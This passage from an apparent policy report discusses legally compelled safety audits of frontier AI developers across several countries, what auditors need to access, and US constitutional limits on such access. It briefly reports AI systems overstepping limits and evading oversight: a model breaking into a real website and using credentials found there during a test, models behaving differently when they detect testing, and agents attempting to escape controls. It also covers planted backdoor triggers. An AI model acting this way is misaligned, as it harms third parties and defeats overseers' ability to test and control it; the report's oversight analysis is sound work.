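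The inquiry's committee wrote to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, on 12 October. It recommended independent safety audits in which experts would have access to company systems and report risks and incidents to the government, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the experts would work inside the companies. The committee also wanted the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, to get early access to new models as a condition of training frontier models in Australia.

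A company can avoid that last condition by training somewhere else. It would affect developers only if Australia's land, power and data centres became attractive enough that they chose to accept it.

The government's own plan, announced on 10 November, would apply more broadly, to every frontier AI company that wishes to operate in Australia, wherever it trains its models. Companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, report incidents rapidly and publish safety frameworks. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. But Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the announcement contained no draft legislation, start date or threshold for deciding which models are covered.

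The committee handed down its final report by 24 November, when Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* covered it. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) counts 46 recommendations. The report fills in some of what the government left out:

- Evaluators would work inside a developer with "employee-like access" to its systems and activities.
- Developers that train abroad could meet the same requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes.
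- Regulators could not penalise a company on the basis of what it had to report about possible unauthorised activity, though they could investigate the same events independently.

The protection for incident reports is reasonable. A regulator loses some evidence, but a company has less reason to consult its lawyers for a month before reporting an incident, and the Medicare case suggests that delay is the more urgent problem.

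None of this is law. The government had aimed to introduce legislation on frontier models by the end of 2026 and pass it in early 2027. On 2 December Piper Alderman still described the reforms as proposals that needed further legislative steps.

### China's filings and inspections

China regulates generative AI mainly as a service to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in 2023. The measures apply to companies that offer people in China a service that generates text, images, audio or video. Article 17 requires a provider to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, as almost any general chatbot could.

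A February 2024 technical document, later turned into a national standard, sets out the assessment. The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90%. The provider draws another 300 from a list of questions the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The provider can do this itself or hire an outside assessor, and it submits the results with its filing. Officials also test models themselves. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that they were sending models batches of questions, many about politically sensitive subjects.

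This makes China one of the few countries where a developer must put its model through a test the state has specified. However, most of the risks in the document concern political, discriminatory or otherwise unlawful content. It sets no pass mark for help with a biological weapon, so a model could score well and still be dangerous in the ways that matter most for frontier AI.

Article 19 also requires providers to assist when the authorities inspect a service. A provider must explain the source, size and type of its training data, its rules for labelling data and how its algorithms work. It must also supply "necessary" technical and data support. An official could argue that this includes running tests on the model or handing over a version without safeguards, but the article doesn't specify either. If no other law provides a penalty, the authorities can warn a provider, order it to correct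 the problem and, if it refuses, suspend the service.

These rules do not cover models that stay inside the company, because Article 2 excludes organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. This exclusion is clearer than the similar European one for research, and it would cover a purely internal agent like the one OpenAI was running in the summer.

The Chinese state can also demand data under Article 35 of the Data Security Law, which requires organisations to cooperate when the police or state security agencies need data to protect national security or investigate crime. The law defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form, which almost certainly includes model weights. The maximum fine for a company that refuses is 500,000 yuan, roughly $70,000, but few Chinese executives would base their response to state security on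 the size of the fine. However, the power is meant for security and criminal investigations, and it does not establish regular audits or a standard for them.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

Under Article 40 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, the Ministry of Science and ICT can investigate AI companies when it suspects a violation of the Act's main duties or receives a complaint. It can demand documents and send officials into a company's offices to examine records and other items. The European Commission has no such express power of entry for general-purpose models. Article 40 has no provision on testing models, so to test one, the ministry would have to argue that a model is one of the items its officials may examine.

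Article 32 contains the duties most relevant to frontier AI. A company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a process for monitoring and handling safety incidents, and send the results to the ministry. These duties apply only above a compute threshold, which a presidential decree sets at 10^26 operations, the same figure as in Illinois. The decree also limits the duties to systems that are technically advanced and pose a serious risk to people's lives, safety or basic rights.

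When the Act came into force, officials reportedly said no Korean model qualified. The safety duties would therefore fall mostly on the largest American developers, if on anyone. Those companies seldom publish how much compute they use, so the ministry may have to ask a developer whether the law applies to it.

The maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000, and the Act as passed lists three grounds for it: failing to tell users they are dealing with AI, failing to appoint a required local representative, and ignoring an order to stop or correct a violation. Refusing to let investigators in is not one of them. The ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines, and said that during this period it would investigate only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths.

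### The four positions compared

The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Country and status | Whom the power binds | What triggers it | Access | Who examines | What happens on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom: voluntary testing | Nobody | The developer's agreement | Whatever the developer grants | AISI | No legal penalty |
| Australia: government proposal | Frontier AI companies that wish to operate there; threshold undecided | Undecided | Independent evaluation; the committee wants employee-like access | Independent evaluators, with a new regulator to enforce | "Significant penalties", amount undecided |
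| China: in force | Providers of generative AI services to the public in China | Filing for services that could influence opinion; official inspections | Explanations of data and algorithms; necessary technical and data support | The provider or an assessor it hires, and officials | Correction orders, suspension of the service, penalties under other laws |
| South Korea: in force, with a grace period for fines | For the safety duties, companies with systems trained on at least 10^26 operations that meet further criteria | A suspected violation or a complaint | Documents and entry to offices | Ministry officials | No listed fine for refusing investigators; up to 30 million won for ignoring a later order |

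### Reaching a developer abroad

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observes that firms headquartered in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. A British regulator could fine a foreign developer and collect the money from its assets in London. It would find it much harder to get model weights from a server in Texas, because American courts generally do not enforce foreign regulatory penalties. Google DeepMind is a partial exception. Its parent company is American, but DeepMind is headquartered in London, so a British court could order its managers to produce documents or answer questions.

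China has authority over its own leading developers but little over OpenAI and Anthropic, which do not officially offer their models there. South Korea requires large foreign AI companies to appoint a local representative if, for example, they have a million daily users in the country. This gives the ministry a local contact, but not access to the companies' model weights.

These governments can threaten to exclude a developer from their markets. Suppose a country provides 2% of a developer's $50 billion in annual revenue. Exclusion would cost the developer $1 billion a year, which is probably enough to make it accept a few weeks of outside testing. It may not be enough to make the developer hand over its weights, especially if forty other countries would then ask for the same. Carrying out the threat would also hurt the government that made it, because businesses and hospitals that rely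 on the model would lose access.

Conditions on selling a model are poorly suited to unreleased models. Nobody in Australia could buy the model that got into the Medicare portal, so banning its sale would have achieved nothing. A law can instead attach conditions to the company. For example, Australia could let OpenAI sell ChatGPT there only if evaluators can examine the models it uses internally. The government's plan seems to allow for this, since it covers companies that operate in Australia and refers to security controls at every stage of development.

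Models with openly published weights are even harder to control, because downloaded copies will keep running even if a government bars the developer from the market. This is a particular concern with Chinese developers, who publish the weights of many of their models.

Smaller countries would have more leverage if they acted together. Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other governments, and the Australian committee would let overseas developers meet their obligations through the network of safety institutes. If Australia legislated on those lines, a developer that refused AISI access might lose a convenient route into the Australian market. This would give AISI some leverage before Britain had a statute of its own. Australia would need to specify which institutes and tests it accepts, because a developer could otherwise choose the least demanding institute.

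## What an auditor must be able to see and do

A legislature that orders an audit has to specify what the auditor may see. If the law requires only "access", a developer could claim to comply by handing over a login for its public chatbot. The auditor's powers should follow from the claims the auditor has to check. An auditor needs only the chatbot to check that it refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, but needs meeting notes and interviews with the people who attended to check that the company would delay a release after a bad test result.

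### Testing the model

An auditor who can only query the released product can check whether it refuses dangerous requests with all its filters in place. Deeper access does not replace this test, because some filters sit outside the model and an auditor who studied only the weights would miss them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include at least black-box access, partly because it shows how the system behaves in practice and exposes fewer of the developer's secrets.

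An auditor can find no failures in a test and still miss rare ones. Suppose an auditor sends 3,000 questions about pathogens, drawn at random from those that users ask, and the product refuses them all. By a standard statistical rule, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If users ask a million such questions, the product could still give up to about 1,000 harmful answers. This estimate also doesn't apply to attackers, because they don't choose questions at random.

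*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) explains why auditors need more than black-box access, which was mostly what outside auditors of the leading models had at the time. There are far too many possible inputs to search. An auditor who sees only answers cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it. And a developer that knows the questions can correct the answers without correcting the underlying flaw.

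To test a developer's claim that its model *cannot* help someone make a bioweapon, an auditor needs a version with the safeguards removed, because the finished product may refuse to help even if the model has the knowledge.

An auditor can fine-tune a model, which means training the finished model further on a small set of examples, to check whether a dangerous ability would stay suppressed if someone else retrained the model. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. A developer that lets customers fine-tune its model, publishes the weights or has them stolen is relying on the ability staying suppressed, whether or not it has tested this. The auditor does not need a copy of the weights, because the developer can run the training on its own servers.

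An auditor needs to work with the model's weights and activations to look for hidden triggers. Someone might have planted a phrase in the training data that makes the model drop its safeguards, and an auditor is unlikely to guess that phrase by trying different prompts. With the weights, an auditor can calculate gradients, which show how small changes to an input would push the model towards a forbidden answer, and use them to guide the search.

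Activations can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. An auditor who can only query the chatbot is limited to collecting conversations and looking for flattery. An auditor with access to the activations can also train a simple program to tell from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the program can't, the model probably isn't using that information, though the program may have been too weak to detect it.

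### Records and people

Many safety claims are about the company, so testing a model cannot settle them. Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box access" for access to code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results.

Training records show how a model came to behave as it does. A developer may claim that it kept pathogen research out of the training data, or that it never rewarded the model for deceiving people. An auditor could check the first claim by searching the data, and the second by comparing the model's answers during training with the scores they received.

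A developer may also claim that it has disclosed all its large models. The auditor can check this only by accounting for how the developer's chips were used. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Together they perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second and would reach 10^26, the threshold in several statutes, in about 29 days, so a one-month gap in the cluster's records is enough to hide the training of a frontier model.

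Logs of internal use record what models have done inside the company. An auditor needs them to check a claim that no internal agent has tried to escape its controls, since laboratory tests show only how an agent behaves during the test. The auditor also needs incident files to check a claim that a known failure was isolated and that the company has fixed its cause. According to Tom's Guide, METR's proposed method for investigating incidents combines transcripts with employee interviews and a study of the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour.

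Auditors can check some claims about how a company makes decisions only by interviewing employees. For example, a form may show that a manager approved a release, but an engineer may remember that the manager signed it before the test results arrived. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots".

Employees will be candid with auditors only if they think it is safe. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. Even if OpenAI's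 account is right, a legal right to interview staff who have such fears would help auditors little unless the law also protected those staff from retaliation.

### Four levels of assurance

The access an auditor needs also depends on how much the auditor is willing to trust the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the auditing institute AVERI, defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The cost estimates come from the paper, which describes them as very uncertain.

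| Level | Duration | Typical access | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with filters on or off; some internal documents; key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Partial view of the model's internals; samples of training logs; compute records; interviews across several teams | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
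| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system, process or decision | Tampered monitoring systems; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The access in AAL-3, plus hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

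The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 it judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

AAL-1 is a poor target for a statute. Auditors at that level take most of what the company tells them at face value, but the law compels audits because some companies may not be candid. AAL-2 is more suitable, and $1 million is only 0.2% of the revenue at which the Illinois audit duty begins. However, an Illinois auditor would struggle to reach AAL-2 without the right to interview staff. Legislators could reserve AAL-3 for companies that have already misled an auditor, and wait for better technology before requiring AAL-4.

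### What evaluators received in 2026

Evaluators in 2026 often had deep access to one part of a company and little or none to the rest. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigate on site. They initially had two days. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones.

The investigators had more material than they could read in that time, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. An auditor who receives every log but has only six days to study them therefore doesn't have full access in any useful sense.

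The assessments that OpenAI announced in November last longer. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo Research has four months to examine relevant code and datasets, training results that include the model's reasoning and rewards, and intermediate checkpoints, which it can query. This is much more than a customer or an ordinary tester would see.

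Apollo and OpenAI soon disagreed about whether Apollo's access was enough. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote in early December that OpenAI had interpreted the audit's entire scope as part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Chen said that evaluators had access to the company's largest training run so far, with transcripts, monitoring systems and staff contact, and that Apollo could request more.

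Both descriptions could be accurate. The run is OpenAI's largest use of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers, so it contains a great deal of evidence. But Apollo also wants to establish whether models have tried to subvert their controls during internal use, and records from one stage of one model's training cannot settle that. Neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused. Written requests with deadlines for a reply would have left a record showing who was right.

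METR can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from the same run and choose its own priorities within it, according to terms quoted by thezvi. But METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, and its October proposal called for access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, can examine activations at OpenAI, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to an audit. METR's terms at Anthropic, which include company laptops and internal tools, come closest to the employee-like access that both companies promised.

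### Visits and permanent presence

OpenAI has acknowledged that models can behave differently when they detect a test, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*. A power limited to scheduled tests is therefore weak. A one-off audit also goes out of date quickly, since a developer can retrain a model or change its filters the week after the auditor leaves.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long dealt with the second problem by stationing resident inspectors at operating power plants. Its rules give them "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular plant employees, subject to security and safety checks. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. Sam Altman's promise of "employee-like access" resembles this standard, which nuclear operators have had to meet by law for decades.

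Regulators also assign examiners permanently to large American banks. These examiners can follow a problem from one quarter to the next, whereas a visiting auditor might see only a quarter in which the accounts looked good. Federal law lets national bank examiners look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath.

Inspectors who are permanently present may still fail to act. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, and the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that supervisors had moved too slowly. Inspectors may also grow too close to the people they inspect. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that embedding auditors alongside AI company staff was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the inspectors would reduce this danger, but new inspectors would know the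 company less well.

A small resident team, joined by specialists for particular tests, would probably work best. Brundage and colleagues recommend more frequent checks for things that change faster. Auditors would review a company's safety culture once or twice a year, examine training runs and incidents as they happen, and monitor a product's behaviour automatically. Residents could do much of the routine work and would know when to call in a specialist, such as a biologist.

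### Keeping the access secure

Developers have good reason to be careful with this access, because a stolen copy of a model's weights would run without the filters the developer places around the model. The auditor also has to keep the test questions secret from the developer.

The simplest safeguard is to have auditors work in a room at the developer's premises, on monitored computers with no way to copy files out. The International Atomic Energy Agency has used on-site inspection for decades, and Casper and colleagues report that it has more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. They also point out that developers already trust employees with these secrets, even though rivals regularly try to hire them. An auditor under an equally strict confidentiality duty need not pose a greater risk.

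The developer can host the tools for remote audits. The auditor writes a test, which they could first develop on a mock model, and the developer's servers run it on the real model and return only the results. This allows most white-box tests without handing over the weights, but some results, such as certain products of weights and activations, might let someone reconstruct the weights. The developer may also be able to see the test. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a chip that even the machine's owner should not be able to read, could address both concerns. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried them, but only on small systems outside production.

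Staged disclosure limits how many people see the most sensitive material. The whole audit team might read a summary of an incident, and if it didn't match the logs, two members could read the full transcripts on site. Companies already use restricted groups like this, called "clean teams", in mergers, so that a buyer can assess a rival's secrets without the buyer's sales staff learning them.

Some tests belong in a secure government facility because the questions are classified. A government scientist cannot type classified knowledge of nuclear weapons into a company's computer to test whether a model can produce the same information. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, has tested Anthropic's Claude in a top-secret environment for this reason.

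The test environment must also keep the model contained. In one outside cybersecurity test of an OpenAI model, the fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and a configuration mistake had left the environment connected to the internet. The model broke into the real site and used credentials it found there, according to OpenAI. An auditor should confirm that the environment is isolated before the test starts.

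Developers have discussed having their own employees watch embedded evaluators, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. An observer might protect trade secrets, but would also learn what the tests are and discourage engineers from telling the evaluators anything awkward for the company. Logging which files the evaluators open would give much of the same protection with less interference.

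### A model access clause

The wording below is a proposal, and no law in force contains all of it. The table lists seven elements of an access clause and what an auditor would lose without each one.

| Element | Proposed wording | What the auditor would miss without it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The auditor may start work when a major training run begins and may return without notice. The developer must answer requests within five working days, or within 24 hours after a serious incident. | Problems that arise and do damage before release; behaviour between scheduled visits |
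| Model versions | Access covers every version the developer has kept or uses, including internal models, training checkpoints and versions with safeguards removed. The auditor may fine-tune each version and examine its weights and activations. | A research model that the company never sells; abilities hidden behind refusals; planted triggers |
| Compute | The developer must provide enough computing power and its own testing tools, and account for the use of its chips. | Abilities that appear only in long or well-equipped tests; undisclosed training runs |
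| Staff | The auditor may interview any employee or contractor in private. The developer may not punish anyone for answering. | Skipped tests that nobody recorded; objections that managers overruled |
| Records | The developer must supply unredacted training data and rewards, internal test results, usage logs, incident files and release decisions. | Whether the company caused a failure, knew about it or had seen it before |
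| Retesting | After a fix or other material change, the auditor may repeat any test on the version in use and add new ones. | Fixes that work only on the original test questions |
| Right to report | The auditor sends the full report to the regulator and the developer at the same time, and publishes the conclusions and a list of refused requests. The developer may ask the regulator to remove specific secrets from the public version, but not a conclusion. | Nothing, but the regulator and the public might never learn what the auditor found |

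The compute entry matters because a weak test can make a capable model look harmless. OpenAI notes that a model's performance also depends on the "harness", the software that lets it use tools, keep track of its work and recover from mistakes. An auditor with a poor harness and an hour of computing time could easily miss a capability that a criminal would find in a week.

The law needs to protect an auditor's right to report because contracts can take it away. Reuters saw a contract that barred evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before control their conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. An auditor appointed under a statute might also be new to the company, which would then have an understandable reason to want the same control.

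The clause should also require the auditor to link each request to a claim under examination, so that a question about bioweapons safeguards doesn't become a search through unrelated business plans. If the developer objects, an independent official should decide within a week, using a secure copy of the disputed material if necessary. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors may do. A refusal to produce test logs would then count against the company's claim that it ran the tests.

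Existing powers and bills cover different parts of the clause. The European Commission has an express right to weights but not to interviews, while assessors under the FRONTIER Act would have the reverse. If legislators had to compromise, the safest requirement to drop would be that developers pay for computing power. A government could pay for that itself, but it could not buy a substitute for the internal models or for the engineers who know what happened.

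## Constitutional and procedural limits on compelled access

An American developer that receives a legal demand for its model weights can challenge the demand in court as an unreasonable search, a taking of its property or compelled speech. If the demand comes from a private auditor, the developer can also argue that the government has improperly handed its powers to a private party. If a state is behind the demand, the developer can argue that the state is regulating business outside its borders. Courts have decided almost nothing about AI audits, so predictions about these challenges rest on cases from other industries, including salt, hotels, pesticides and pork.

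### Searches and warrants

The Fourth Amendment protects companies as well as people from unreasonable searches. A developer could argue that an auditor who reads its files and runs its models is searching its property without a warrant or any sign that it broke the law.

This argument is weak for documents. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the FTC had told salt producers to file reports showing that they were obeying an earlier order. The Supreme Court upheld the demand and wrote that an agency may investigate "even just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. The agency must have authority for the inquiry, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant. A demand for every test a developer ran on its model's knowledge of pathogens would very probably meet these requirements, but a demand for "everything about safety"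 might be too indefinite.

The requirements are stricter when a regulator wants to visit a company's premises. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), a federal workplace safety inspector arrived at a plumbing and electrical business in Idaho, and the owner refused to let him into the working areas. The Court held that the inspector needed a warrant. But an agency can get such a warrant without evidence of a violation if it shows that it chose the business under a neutral plan, such as inspecting every large developer twice a year. A judge can also issue the warrant without telling the company first, so the regulator can still make surprise visits.

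The Court lets inspectors enter without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), it upheld a warrantless police search for stolen cars in a Brooklyn junkyard and set three conditions for such inspections. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the statute must limit their timing and scope enough to substitute for a warrant. *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) narrowed the exception. The Court struck down, 5–4, a city rule that made it a crime for hotels to refuse to show police their guest registers. It observed that it had recognised only four closely regulated industries in 45 years: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards.

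Frontier AI would probably not qualify as a "closely regulated" industry today, because the American laws on it date from the past two years and mostly require developers to publish information. A government could still make a respectable argument that it should qualify in the future. The *Patel* majority noted that hotels pose no "clear and significant risk to the public welfare", which is harder to say of a model that can help with a bioweapon. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a mining case, the Court thought it would be absurd if nuclear power could never qualify merely because its regulation was new. After some years of licensing and routine inspections, courts might treat frontier AI more like nuclear power than hotels.

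Legislators can avoid that argument by giving developers what the hotels in *Patel* lacked, which was a chance to object to a neutral decision-maker before being punished. An audit statute could give a developer ten days to raise objections before a judge, or before an administrative judge outside the agency, and require it to preserve its logs and checkpoints in the meantime. In a real emergency, officials can act without a warrant.

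Daily penalties could undermine this arrangement. At the FRONTIER Act's $1 million a day, a developer that objected in good faith for 60 days and then lost could owe $60 million. Since *Ex parte Young* (1908), courts have been wary of penalties so steep that they deter companies from challenging a law. Congress could address this by adding a sentence that stops penalties from accruing while a reasonable objection is pending.

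A government cannot avoid these rules by hiring private auditors. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the US Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests that private railways gave their staff, because federal regulations had required or encouraged the tests. It then upheld the tests on safety grounds.

### Trade secrets and physical access

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property without paying for it. A developer's strongest precedent is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), in which the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency its research on pesticides. Between 1972 and 1978, federal law guaranteed the confidentiality of such secrets, and the Court held that violating that guarantee would be a taking. Data submitted after 1978 had no such protection, because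 companies by then had notice of how the agency would use and disclose it, and Monsanto could decide whether to seek registration of its pesticides on those terms.

So a legislature should state its disclosure rules before it collects anything, and keep to them. An auditor who reads a developer's secrets under a duty of confidentiality leaves them secret. Publication is where the risk lies, and even then the usual remedy is compensation rather than a court order stopping the audit. (For published weights, the compensation could be enormous.)

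A developer might reply that *Monsanto* involved a company seeking a government registration, whereas nobody needs a licence to sell a chatbot in Illinois. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to treat selling raisins as a special privilege for which the government could demand something in return. But it distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about hazardous substances and information on their hazards. A record of an AI system's dangerous capabilities seems closer to the pesticide data in *Monsanto* than to the raisins in *Horne*.

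More recently, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, considered the disclosure of trade secrets reported to a state in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). Oregon requires drug companies to explain large price increases and can publish their trade secrets if the public interest requires it. By December 2023, companies had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets, and Oregon had disclosed none of them. The court rejected the claim that any publication would automatically be a taking. It found that the economic harm, the companies' reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action did not support a challenge to the law as a whole.

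Elon Musk's company xAI made a similar claim against California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The judge called xAI's description of its secrets "generalized", according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries without apparent trouble. xAI may do better with a fuller record, especially since AB 2013 also covers systems released before the law existed. An audit of old checkpoints could raise the same complaint, but only if the auditor's findings disclosed the secrets.

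Requiring a developer to host auditors in its offices raises a separate question of whether the access is a taking of property. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a California rule letting union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, was a taking, even though the access was not permanent. A resident auditor working eight hours a day for 230 days would be there for 1,840 hours a year, about five times the 360 hours allowed to the organisers.

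The hours of access would probably not decide the case. The Court wrote that health and safety inspections will generally not be takings, and that a search consistent with the Fourth Amendment takes no property right from the owner. An audit law that satisfies the Fourth Amendment would therefore avoid most of the takings problem. The government's position would be weaker if it gave desks to advocacy groups with no defined task, since they would begin to resemble the organisers. Even then, the compensation it owed might be little more than rent.

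### Facts and opinions in a compelled report

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain the standards a court might apply:

- Under *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisement that left out costs clients might owe, the government can require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a product or service. The requirement must reasonably relate to a substantial interest and must not be unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws pass.
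- Under *Central Hudson* (1980), a law on commercial speech must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- Strict scrutiny applies to most other compelled speech. The government needs a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law, and it usually loses.

The dispute is mostly over which standard of review applies. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer*, which covers factual and uncontroversial disclosures, to notices that California required in pregnancy centres, because they concerned abortion, a controversial topic. Companies have since argued, with some success, that many other required disclosures are controversial too.

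The social media case *X Corp. v. Bonta* shows where factual disclosure can turn into compelled opinion. A California law required platforms to report twice a year on how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation (Midpage, *X Corp. v. Bonta*, 2024). The trial judge approved this under *Zauderer*, but the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and blocked the reports. It suggested that California could make platforms publish policies they already had. In another case, the court blocked reports on the risks that online services pose to children, because companies had to "opine on" harmful content.

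A 9 November 2026 ruling on climate reports is an even closer parallel to a compelled AI risk report. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) describes the split decision in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. California may, for now, make large companies report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy. It probably can't make them report their suppliers' and customers' emissions, or publish assessments of their financial risks from climate change. The court saw those assessments as predictions and value judgments on a politically contested subject.

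A law might require a developer to report, "We put 3,000 questions about pathogens to the model before release, and it answered 12 of them." This is a fact about a product, like a company's own emissions. If the law also required the developer to state, "We consider the risk of a mass-casualty attack acceptably low," it would be compelling a prediction and a judgment, and that requirement would be vulnerable to a constitutional challenge under the climate ruling.

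California, New York and Illinois all require risk disclosures from frontier developers, so part of each law is open to constitutional challenge, but the states have decent defenses. A report on a chatbot's dangers concerns a product customers can buy, so it is more closely tied to commerce than a report on a company's exposure to future climate legislation. Developers also assess the risks using their own safety frameworks, although the states define catastrophic risk for them. I predict that the duty to publish a framework will survive and that the duty to publish risk forecasts could go either way in California. The federal appeals courts covering New York and Illinois do not have to follow the Ninth Circuit.

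If a court applied strict scrutiny, preventing mass deaths would surely count as a compelling interest. It would be harder to show that the public needs the forecast from the developer itself, when the state could read it in confidence. The Ninth Circuit considers even a confidential report compelled speech, but in *Stolfi* it treated drug companies' reports to Oregon as commercial speech and upheld the reporting requirement, including the duty to explain why prices had risen. Judge Carlos Bea dissented on that duty, so even an explanation given to a regulator is open to challenge.

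xAI's challenge to AB 2013 also includes a free speech claim, and so far it has gone fairly well for California. In March 2026 the trial judge refused to block the law. He applied *Central Hudson* and rejected xAI's claim that the summaries were an attempt to influence what its models say. But he also found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, as extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show. At the appeal hearing on 18 November, the judges appeared sceptical of xAI and brought up the drug and climate rulings, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They had published no decision by 28 November.

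A win for California would settle little about audits, because a summary of training data contains few judgments. The climate ruling may not last. It was 2–1, and the partial dissent would have blocked the emissions reports too, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*. The full Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court could review the ruling.

Audits are easier to defend against compelled-speech challenges than self-written risk reports. The developer supplies test results and records, and the auditor, who took the job willingly, supplies the opinion. If the auditor or the state publishes that opinion, the developer has not been forced to express it. Illinois instead requires the developer to publish a summary of its own audit. Having the auditor publish the summary would make the law easier to defend and probably make the summary more candid.

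### Private auditors with public powers

Congress can't give government power to a private body that no public agency supervises. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*, it upheld a revised scheme in which the producers proposed prices and a federal commission decided. A developer would argue that *Carter Coal* also bars an independent verification organization (IVO) from deciding whether the developer's safeguards are adequate.

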